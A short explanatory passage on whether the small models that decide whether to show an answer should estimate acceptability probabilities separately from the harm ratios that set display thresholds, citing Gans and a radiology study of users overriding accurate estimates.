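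The case for separation is strongest for the smaller models that decide whether to show an answer. Such a model can learn to estimate the probability q that an answer is acceptable without any information about how harmful each kind of mistake is. If showing a bad answer does nine times as much harm as withholding a good one, the system should show answers with q of at least 0.9. If the ratio later falls to four, the threshold drops to 0.8 and the model doesn't need retraining. Gans shows that building the ratio into training can make the estimates less informative, and no later choice of threshold can recover what the model didn't learn. But the advantage of separation depends on people using the probabilities well. Radiologists in one study that Gans cites often overrode accurate estimates with worse judgments, and for such users a simpler tool with the ratio built in may work better.
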